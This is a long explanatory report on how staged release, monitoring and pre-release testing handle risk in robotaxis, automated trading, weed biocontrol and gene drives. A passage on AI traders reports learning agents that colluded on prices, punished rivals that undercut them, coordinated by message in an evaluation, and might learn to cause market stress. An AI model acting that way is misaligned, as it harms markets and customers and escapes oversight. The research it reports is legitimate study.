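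The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own research programme. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent less frequent than the benchmark (interval 87 to 99 per cent), and its intersection crashes that set off an airbag were 91 per cent less frequent (interval 76 to 98 per cent). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

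*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a smaller but still large difference. Companies report minor scrapes that an ordinary driver would not report to the police, so the researchers read the description of each crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. This left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of 64 is about 49 to 82, which gives a reduction of roughly 60 to 76 per cent, without allowing for mistakes in sorting the crashes.

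IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two sources cover different years and count different crashes, and Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It seems clear that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers overall, but how much less depends heavily on choices like these.

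Waymo also adjusts the human injury figures upwards, because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 per cent to about 74, so the adjustment accounts for little of the reduction. Waymo counts about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with the 58 that average human drivers would have had. A true average of nearly nine could produce a count of three by chance, but nine would still be about 85 per cent below the human figure.

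The question of how Waymo's injury rate on city streets compares with the average driver's is therefore close to settled. That average includes drunk and exhausted people. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers travel. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

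Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. A fleet that halved the human death rate would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles to show it, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Waymo would reach that total in nearly five years at its early 2026 pace. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the cities in it have little snow. In the IIHS study, robotaxis drove about one mile for every 4,400 that people drove in the same places, so the results provide little evidence about streets where robotaxis are a large share of the traffic.

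### Removing the driver

Waymo makes a safety case before it lets a new version of its system drive alone. The main claim of the case is "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo divides the possible hazards into categories, sets a standard for each, and checks every candidate release against those standards. The checks cover the vehicle's hardware, its driving and the running of the fleet. Waymo also commissions an independent analysis of this process.

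Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, many of which involve speeding or drink. It cannot reveal kinds of crash that human drivers never have, because the researchers simulated only crashes that human drivers had.

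Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, with a limited start in Austin in 2024. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that by November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 cities and approached each new one with closed-course trials, followed by phased testing on public roads. Waymo argues that good results in existing cities build confidence that its approval process will work in new ones. Certifiers of flight software use a similar argument, and both arguments hold only to the extent that the next step resembles the earlier ones.

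### Cruise, and the closed freeway lanes

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but Cruise's engineers had evidently not allowed for a person under the car.

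California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later admitted that a report to the federal safety regulator had left out the dragging.

Waymo's trouble on freeways was less violent but lasted longer. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. By June 2026 its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports. Waymo stopped using freeways in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. A software recall means notifying the regulator and sending out an update. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026),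 the software either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo's driverless cars returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of them drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway service elsewhere. A further recall followed, still without a final fix. It covered 4,488 cars according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, but 3,871 according to another report.

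Waymo said that the November construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. Such incidents don't count toward a crash rate, so a fleet can have an excellent crash record and still have a serious fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

### When releasing and watching is good enough

Staged release is a reasonable substitute for advance proof when failures are bounded, visible and reversible. One robotaxi can injure only a few people. Passengers, police and bystanders see what it does, and federal rules require companies to report crashes. If something goes wrong, the operator can withdraw the cars from a road or a city within hours. Waiting also has a downside, since human drivers were killing roughly 32,000 people a year in the United States when Kalra and Paddock wrote. AI developers now release their models in stages too, which is reasonable under the same conditions.

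Cruise's false report shows that what outsiders can learn about crashes depends partly on companies reporting them honestly. Someone also has to collect the figures, and Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

Withdrawing the cars has been easier than repairing them. Waymo's first freeway fix lasted less than four months. Its fix for cars that drove past stopped school buses may have failed as well. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, found that most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had installed the corrected software. A regulator can rely more on a freeway ban than on a promised repair. But withdrawal is easy only while few people depend on the service. Los Angeles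 could manage without its thousand or so robotaxis, but not if they had replaced most of its cars.

### The same fault in every car

Staged release limits harm less well when every car has the same fault. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas a software update can give thousands of robotaxis the same fault overnight. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May 2026 because they might drive into floodwater, and that regulators estimated all of them had the defect. The software detected the water and slowed the car, but still drove into it. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that a creek in San Antonio swept away an empty car on 20 April, about two weeks after another had to be pulled from high water. Waymo had sent new restrictions to every affected car by the end of that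 day, so shared software can spread a fix as quickly as a fault.

Fixing a fault in time depends on detecting it early. In early 2026, Waymo's cars drove roughly half a million miles a day. At their usual rate, they would have two or three injury crashes a week. If an update made them only as safe as average human drivers, the number would rise to about 13, and Waymo would probably notice within two weeks. But even at the average human rate, the fleet would have only about one fatal crash every six months, so a fault that caused deaths without causing more injuries could go unnoticed for a long time.

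An outside event can also trigger a fault in many cars at once. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025. Nobody could learn from the first car's failure in time to help the others. The consequences were mild because the cars stopped. If a storm or a particular date caused thousands of cars to do something dangerous, the harm could far exceed what one human driver could cause, although a city could still measure the damage and recover.

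An operator can reduce this danger by sending each update to a few cars first. Expanding from city to city does not have the same effect if all the cities then receive the update together. But a small trial takes longer to reveal a fault. If Waymo gave an update to 1 per cent of its cars, those cars would drive about 5,000 miles a day. Even if the update made them as dangerous as average human drivers, they would have an injury crash only about once every seven or eight weeks. Operators therefore have to watch for lesser signs, such as hard braking, near misses and wrong turns into closed lanes. Those signs revealed the freeway fault before anyone was hurt. They would probably have been less help with the Cruise fault, which could appear only after a collision left a person under the car.

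## Automated trading and failures that arise from interaction

A trading program deals largely with other programs, which react to its orders within a fraction of a second. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices lost more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Investigators never traced the crash to a malfunctioning program.

### The flash crash

The crash began in the market for E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Staff of the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the shares regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Prices had been falling all day on fears about European government debt, and buyers were scarce. A mutual fund company then started a program to sell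 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume each minute, regardless of price or time.

| Time in New York | Events |
|---|---|
| 2.32 pm | The fund company's program starts to sell. High-frequency traders are among the buyers. |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | The high-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have bought, and the price falls by about 3 per cent. |
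| 2.45:13 to 2.45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, and end up holding only about 200 more. |
| 2.45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2.45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then starts to recover. |
| 2.40 to 3.00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. |
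| 3.08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the drop. |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell all day but hold very little at any moment. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) examines every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. The fastest firms together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower firms in the same business never held more than 1,500. They could keep only a small part of what the fund company was selling, so they sold the rest on. Other traders bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall in prices to the stock market.

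When high-frequency traders resold contracts to one another, they added to the volume that set the pace of the fund company's program. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in the following minute, and ignore everything else in the market. Then:

sales next minute = 0.09 × m × sales this minute

Sales die away if m is below about 11 and grow if it is above. The real market was more complicated, but the sale took only about 20 minutes. The same company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts by methods that took price and time into account.

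A separate crisis followed in individual shares. According to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash*, many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had systems that paused, as designed, when prices moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether to restart them, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each pause protected the firm involved, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares sold for a cent.

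### The dispute over the cause

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that it had disrupted the market. In a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said that its 75,000 contracts were about 1 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day and that some 250 firms had been active while the market fell. The percentage understates the sale's significance, because much of the day's volume consisted of contracts that traders bought and resold almost at once, while Waddell & Reed needed buyers who would keep its 75,000.

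Nanex, a market data company, argued that the selling program never placed orders that would execute immediately against existing bids, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the program's orders were of this type. Menkveld and Yueshen also suspected that the usual link between futures prices and share prices had broken down, which would have kept away the traders best able to absorb the sale.

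High-frequency traders got much of the public blame for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these firms' trading and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before it. In a 2014 draft, they had concluded that the firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

In 2015 American prosecutors named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, an individual trader in London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push prices down, and he pleaded guilty the following year. But he had done the same on many other days without a crash, and he had switched his program off before prices fell fastest.

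It seems unlikely that any one of these was the sole cause. Sarao and the high-frequency traders behaved much as they did on ordinary days. The difference on 6 May was that their trading combined with a nervous market and a very large sale made without regard to price.

Firms usually test trading programs against recorded prices, which do not respond to the program's own orders. Such a test would have shown the programs working as specified, with the fund company's program selling 9 per cent of volume and the high-frequency programs keeping their holdings small. To find the crash in advance, someone would have had to run the programs together, as Qi and Guan did with their simulated cars, but trading firms keep their programs secret and change them often. A careful reviewer might still have objected to a sale with no price limit. Adding a limit would have prevented one kind of crash, but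 not all of them. On 15 October 2014 the price of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within about 12 minutes, and official investigators found no single cause.

### Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through an ordinary software fault. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the fault. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg broke a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once it had filled the whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers and nobody checked the installation.

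When trading opened, the eighth server processed customer orders with Power Peg, which no longer stopped once an order was filled. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. Its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails that morning with the words "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not normally read messages of that type. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked.

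Almost any competent check would have found this fault before release. Knight could have compared the files on its eight servers, or sent each one a test order with the switch on. It installed the code in stages over several days, but customers could not use the new function until 1 August, so the early stages did not test the code. The fault was present in a single server, and an inspector could have found it there without knowing anything about the rest of the market, whereas in the flash crash no single server contained such a fault.

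### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents whatever precautions people take. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling.

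Perrow's theory rests on two properties. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot readily see or understand. It has tight coupling if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to stop or substitute something else. A dam is tightly coupled but has simple interactions, while a university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait. Nuclear plants have both properties, as did the market on 6 May 2010.

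According to Perrow, extra safety devices do not solve the problem because they add parts that can interact, as the trading firms' pauses did. He also thought that complex interactions and tight coupling make conflicting demands on an organisation, since the first calls for people on the spot who can improvise and the second calls for rapid obedience to a central plan. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He concluded that societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

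A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power station and American aircraft carriers. On the carriers, officers gave orders through the usual hierarchy in quiet periods, but when flying became intense, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, a combination Perrow had thought impossible. The most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, and their superiors rewarded them for reporting their own mistakes.

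This is good evidence that some organisations can combine central and local control, but weaker evidence that careful organisations can avoid catastrophe indefinitely. The researchers chose these organisations for their good records. Carrier crews also practise landings many times a day, while nobody practises the rare events that matter most in a nuclear war or a market collapse.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. The absence of accidental nuclear war seemed to support the high-reliability view, but the archives contained many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an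 officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

### Whether the theory can be tested

Perrow gave no rate at which normal accidents should occur, so a long period without one does not count against his theory. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, objected in 1999 that the theory lacks clear measures of complexity and coupling and explains only a small share of disasters. Perrow himself blamed most disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, on more ordinary failings. In 2010 he denied that the 2008 financial crisis was a normal accident, although finance was complex and tightly coupled, because he thought bankers had knowingly taken the risks. A theory is difficult to refute if its author can sort cases afterwards in this way. The rival view has a similar weakness, since after any accident its supporters can say the organisation had stopped being highly reliable.

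The more modest claim that complexity makes accidents more frequent can be tested. Frederick Wolf (2001) devised a measure of complexity for American oil refineries and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. This supports the modest claim but does not show that accidents are inevitable. The modest claim is enough for practical purposes, because it suggests that engineers should try to loosen a system's coupling when they cannot simplify it.

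### Tests, halts and price limits

The five-second pause on 6 May loosened the coupling. The exchange's system checks for automatic sell orders that would trigger one another and move the E-mini price by more than 6 index points, or about half a per cent. When it finds such a chain, it stops all trades but lets traders enter, change and cancel orders. An auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts. Unlike the pauses at individual firms, this one applied to both buyers and sellers. The price began to recover as soon as the pause ended, but bargain hunters might have appeared anyway, and one event cannot establish whether the pause caused the recovery.

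American regulators extended the idea to individual shares within weeks. During most of the trading day, a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, in force since 2013, blocks trades in the largest companies' shares at prices more than 5 per cent from their recent average. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Trading across the whole stock market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20 per cent. The lowest threshold used to be 10 per cent, and the market's fall in the flash crash did not quite reach it.

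A halt of this kind can be triggered using only the price and the time, without knowing why the price is falling. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020 as investors reacted to Covid-19, although nobody had designed it for a pandemic. It did not prevent the losses, most of which reflected real bad news, but it gave people time to distinguish the news from the panic. Halts suit markets because trading can stop without killing anyone and exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did after the flash crash.

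Trading halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, and the gaps left traders unable to work out what many investment funds were worth. On 4 January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. Investors appear to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the halt closed the market on two of its first four days. The regulator then withdrew it. Because traders adapt to safety rules, regulators need to set the thresholds carefully, even if they do not need to forecast the cause of the next crash.

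Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms to test trading algorithms before deployment, check that they work in stressed markets, and keep a means of switching them off. The CFTC raised similar ideas in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, proposed testing rules in 2015, and dropped them in 2020 in favour of general principles. Such tests are useful against faults like Knight's. They are much less useful against another flash crash, because a firm can replay an old crisis but cannot reproduce how its rivals' current programs would respond. Firms also do not always comply with the rules. When Knight failed, it lacked controls against erroneous orders that the SEC already required brokers to have.

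### Traders that learn

Traders have begun to use language models, which adds the risk that many programs will make the same mistake. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that AI trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the Bank also warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. It also reports that in June Democrats on a congressional committee sent the SEC 13 questions about herding among AI traders.

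Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike such traders are. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. If N traders each have a remaining variance of σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, then:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

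Only the first term shrinks as traders join. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021, and adding any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. More capable models were also more alike, but this finding rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so it is less certain than the reported statistics suggest.

Ross and colleagues tested three language models, one at a time, in a simulated market. Prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. The result reversed when every trader received the same eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. It still shows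 that traders that make prices more accurate can make them less accurate when everyone has the wrong information.

Wang and Saxena tested whether halts would contain such failures. In their simulation, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like that of 2010 from 9.2 per cent to 17.3 per cent. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, yet the Limit Up-Limit Down pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs. The pause may have been too slow, because it starts only after a 15-second wait and all the agents' orders arrived within one decision cycle. Two other controls removed both effects: an automatic order freeze that did not wait for the language model, and fixed loss limits set outside the model. So the designers of a halt need not predict what will cause a crash, but they do have to assume how fast it will be.

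Trading halts don't prevent collusion, because a price that stays steadily too high never crosses the limit that triggers a halt. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple programs, which learned only by trying prices and keeping the profitable ones, came to charge more than competition would allow. The programs could not communicate, but they cut their own prices to punish a rival that undercut them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, describes a second route to collusion, found in simulated trading, where a shared learning bias makes all the programs trade too cautiously. It also reports that seller agents colluded more when they could communicate. Agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated by message in July 2026, though not in a market.

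High profits alone do not show whether sellers are punishing rivals that cut prices. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for this by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price (from 1.81 to 1.63, for example), and comparing the rival's next move with its move in the original. Both markets use the same random numbers, so the forced cut accounts for nearly all of the difference. Pricing programs of the type Calvano studied responded with cuts 1.3 times as large as the forced one, which made undercutting unprofitable.

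Small language models learned different pricing strategies depending on the rival they trained against. A model that trained against copies of itself settled on a fixed markup and ignored its rival's price. One that trained against a rival that copied its last price kept its own price near the monopoly level, but did not respond when another seller undercut it. A model that trained against a rival that undercut it learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable. When Tran and Yu paired each of the last two models with a copy of itself, both pairs earned about 96 per cent of the extra profit available to a cartel, although only the model that had learned to match cuts could enforce the high price.

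A regulator could not tell those two pairs apart by their profits alone, and would learn little about either from a single model's price. The copying test could be run before release, so it is more useful than waiting for customer complaints. But its results apply only to the rivals tested, and a seller that keeps learning after release may face others.

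## Organisms released into the wild

Nobody can withdraw an insect once it has established itself on a new continent, whereas exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash and Waymo could take its cars off the freeways. Biologists have nevertheless released hundreds of foreign species, most of them insects, to control weeds. Before the later releases, they tested which plants each species would attack, and other biologists have since compared many of those forecasts with what happened. This is probably the best available record of forecasts made before an irreversible release into a complex adaptive system, and the forecasts were more accurate than a sceptic might expect.

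### Testing what an insect will eat

A plant can become a weed in a new country partly because the insects that eat it at home did not travel with it. Classical biological control means importing one of those insects, which practitioners call an agent, and letting it spread. A successful agent maintains its own population at no further cost, but an agent that starts feeding on a crop or a native plant also sustains itself.

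Most plant-eating insects feed on only one or two plant families. Testers therefore start with the weed's closest relatives and move on to more distant ones, adding crops and rare native plants. In a no-choice test, they cage the insect in quarantine with a single plant species and record whether it feeds and lays eggs, and whether the young reach adulthood. In a choice test, they offer the weed as well. A caged insect often accepts plants it would ignore outdoors, so testers also survey its home region to see what it eats there.

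Several countries have used a stem-boring weevil against parthenium, a weed in the daisy family and the weevil's only known host in its native Argentina. *The Host Range and Risk Assessment of the Stem-Boring Weevil, Listronotus setosipennis*, by Weyl and colleagues, reports that Australian researchers assessed the weevil on 68 other plant species, South African researchers on 38 and Ethiopian researchers on 31. Each country approved the weevil after its assessment.

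Testing was not always this thorough. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) divides the history of testing into three periods. Until 1960, researchers either did no tests or checked only that the insect would leave crops alone. Over the next thirty years they tested more of the weed's relatives, but usually chose them from the region the weed came from. From about 1990 they increasingly included plants native to the place where they planned to release the insect.

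### How often the forecasts held

Two reviews have counted the non-target impacts of weed biocontrol worldwide. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) graded the damage to each non-target plant on a five-step scale from minimal to massive, and treated damage as significant if it affected the plant's population, not just individual plants. Hinz and colleagues also compared each attack with what testers could have known before the release.

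| | Suckling and Sforza | Hinz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Species released | 512 (to 2012) | 457 (to 2008) |
| Known to have attacked other plants | 43 (8.4%) | 60 (13.1%) |
| Known or expected to harm a plant population | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%) |

Hinz and colleagues stopped at 2008 because later releases were probably too recent for any trouble to have been published. They found 132 distinct cases in which released organisms attacked the wrong plants. In 70, the information available before release gave reason to expect the attack. In 58, nobody had tested the plant. Testers had tried the plant and wrongly cleared it in only four cases.

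Where evidence existed beforehand, it correctly pointed to an attack in 70 of 74 cases, or about 95 per cent. This figure is somewhat too high, because the reviewers judged after the event what had been predictable, and in 21 of the 70 cases the attack went further than anyone had forecast. Where neither the records nor comparable tests showed whether testers had tried a plant, the reviewers assumed that they had not, so some wrong forecasts could have been counted as missing. Hinz and colleagues also give a failure rate below 1 per cent, but they divide the four failures by all 1,517 releases, most of which led to no known attack.

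The four failures have ordinary explanations. In New Zealand, testers had offered a seed beetle a choice between its target, broom, and a fodder tree called tree lucerne. Outdoors, the beetle can be active when broom has no suitable pods, so it cannot choose broom. The moths released against gorse included some from a source nobody had tested. A leaf beetle fed on sunflowers after pollen from its usual host had landed on them. In each case the test was sound for the conditions in the cage, but conditions outside differed. None of the four did significant harm to the plants involved.

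The worst damage came from insects whose behaviour was fairly easy to foresee. In the late 1960s, officials released a European weevil, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, against invasive thistles in North America. Testers had tried it on only one native thistle of the genus most at risk, although European records already showed that it used several related genera. Ranchers wanted the invasive thistles gone, and few people then valued the native ones much. The weevil now threatens at least two native species. The decision resembles the one behind the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software met requirements that were themselves unsafe.

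The cactus moth was already famous for clearing prickly pear from Australia when people released it in 1957 on Caribbean islands, where they considered some native cacti weeds. From there it reached Florida, either on its own or in nursery plants, and it now endangers one of the rarest cacti in North America. A feeding test would have predicted the moth's diet well enough, but the people who released it had considered only the islands.

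Testing seems to have improved as well. The share of releases followed by an attack on a non-target plant fell from 14.8 per cent in the first period to 5.3 per cent in the third, though there has been less time for attacks to appear after the newest releases. The share of agents that could live on such a plant indefinitely fell from 12 per cent to 1 per cent.

Forecasts of what a released insect will eat work because they address a narrow question. Ecosystems are highly complex and adaptive, but an insect's diet depends on chemistry and habits that evolve slowly, and testers can measure it in a cage. Suckling and Sforza found no significant evidence that released insects had shifted to new kinds of host. Engineers usually have to contend with parts that behave differently once they join the whole system, but this problem is much smaller for an insect's diet.

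Tests can also be too strict. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues examined five insects that had controlled weeds in the United States. They found that laboratory tests had generally predicted the danger to other plants correctly or exaggerated it, and they thought regulators would probably reject all five insects today. When regulators reject an insect, the invasive weed remains or farmers have to spray it.

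### The cane toad

Queensland's sugar industry released the cane toad in 1935 after doing almost none of this work. Government researchers brought about 100 toads from Hawaii, bred them, and released about 2,400 young toads within about two months. They wanted the toads to eat beetles whose grubs damage sugar cane. Their main evidence came from Puerto Rico, where toads' stomachs had contained plenty of cane pests.

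Nobody checked whether toads could catch Queensland's beetles. They mostly could not, because the adult beetles feed high on the plant and the grubs live underground. Nobody checked what would happen to an animal that ate a toad either, although the toad's skin glands produce a strong poison and Australia has no native toads. The entomologist Walter Froggatt objected at the time, and the federal government stopped further releases for some months before allowing them to resume. The toads have since spread over more than a million square kilometres. Numbers of large monitor lizards and of quolls, cat-sized marsupial predators, fell steeply in many places as the toads arrived.

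A ten-minute test with a captive lizard and a toad might have revealed the danger, because the worst harm was to the animals that ate the toads. But someone would have had to think of running that test. A test of the toad's diet would have shown only that it eats nearly anything. The good record described above comes from specialist plant-eaters tested on plants, and it gives little support to forecasts about other kinds of animal.

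### What the record leaves out

The reviewers counted only attacks that somebody had noticed and reported. They searched the literature and asked experts, and Hinz and colleagues also used theses and unpublished reports, but neither team could survey the plants directly. Missing surveys affect the figures even in New Zealand, which has probably looked hardest. Eight of its 50 agents, or 16 per cent, are known to attack other plants, but biologists had systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50. Measured against those 33, the figure is 24 per cent.

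Monitoring is poor even for intended effects. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* reports on a review of more than 425 papers, most of which used designs unsuited to measuring how biocontrol insects affected the growth of weed populations. Unintended effects have presumably had less attention.

Some agents also look safe only because they died out. Suckling and Sforza cite an estimate that about 61 per cent of agents establish themselves. If that applies to their 512 species, the four harmful ones make up about 1.3 per cent of those that established, rather than 0.8 per cent of all 512. Suckling and Sforza also work in biological control, a field that benefits from a good safety record.

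Even so, only a great deal of missing evidence would overturn the general result. Suckling and Sforza argue that somebody would probably have noticed a plant population collapsing, which is more plausible for a showy plant in a well-studied country than for an obscure plant elsewhere. If they had missed three serious cases for each one they found, the rate of serious cases would be about 3 per cent. A country plagued by weeds might accept that risk from an insect, but the same risk would be indefensible if a single failure could ruin everyone.

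Indirect effects are a bigger gap because testers can hardly forecast them. *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* describes assessing direct attack as straightforward, but says of effects through food webs that "our ability to assess these meaningfully all but vanishes". Part of the reason is that insects are tested in quarantine, where they have no food web.

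Suckling and Sforza found four indirect effects worth grading and regarded two as unproven. Flies released to control knapweed form galls that deer mice eat, and mouse numbers rose. Beetles that strip saltcedar, an invasive tree, may deprive an endangered songbird of nesting sites, and the United States stopped people from moving the beetles between states. In both cases the insects attacked the intended plant. Where another beetle cleared St John's wort, other weeds often replaced it.

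### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic modification that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which the World Health Organization estimates killed 610,000 people in 2024. Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, has built a drive that disrupts a gene called *doublesex*. Females that inherit the drive from both parents cannot reproduce, but males still spread it.

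News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that the drive suppressed mosquitoes over the course of a year in large indoor cages designed to resemble natural conditions. In December 2025 the researchers reported a second version, which also produces mostly males and eliminated caged populations without the mosquitoes becoming resistant.

The World Health Organization's guidance on modified mosquitoes, issued in 2014 and revised in 2021, sets out four phases: laboratory studies, small confined trials (for example in a large outdoor cage or on an isolated site), staged releases in the open, and continued monitoring after a country adopts the technology. Developers should move to the next phase only if the results of the current one justify it.

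An open-air trial is sensible for a modification that fades away. In the first American trial of this kind with modified mosquitoes, in the Florida Keys, the company Oxitec released males carrying a gene that kills female offspring. Popular Science's *The first US trial to release GMO mosquitoes just ended* reports that the gene lasted about three generations. Because the gene died out largely on its own, the trial's designers could choose how much to put at risk.

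With a drive, the number of insects released no longer limits the number affected. Suppose that mosquitoes mate at random, that the drive copies itself perfectly, and that it does its carriers no harm. Only a mosquito with two drive-free copies of the gene can then pass one on, so:

drive-free share of gene copies in the next generation = (drive-free share now)²

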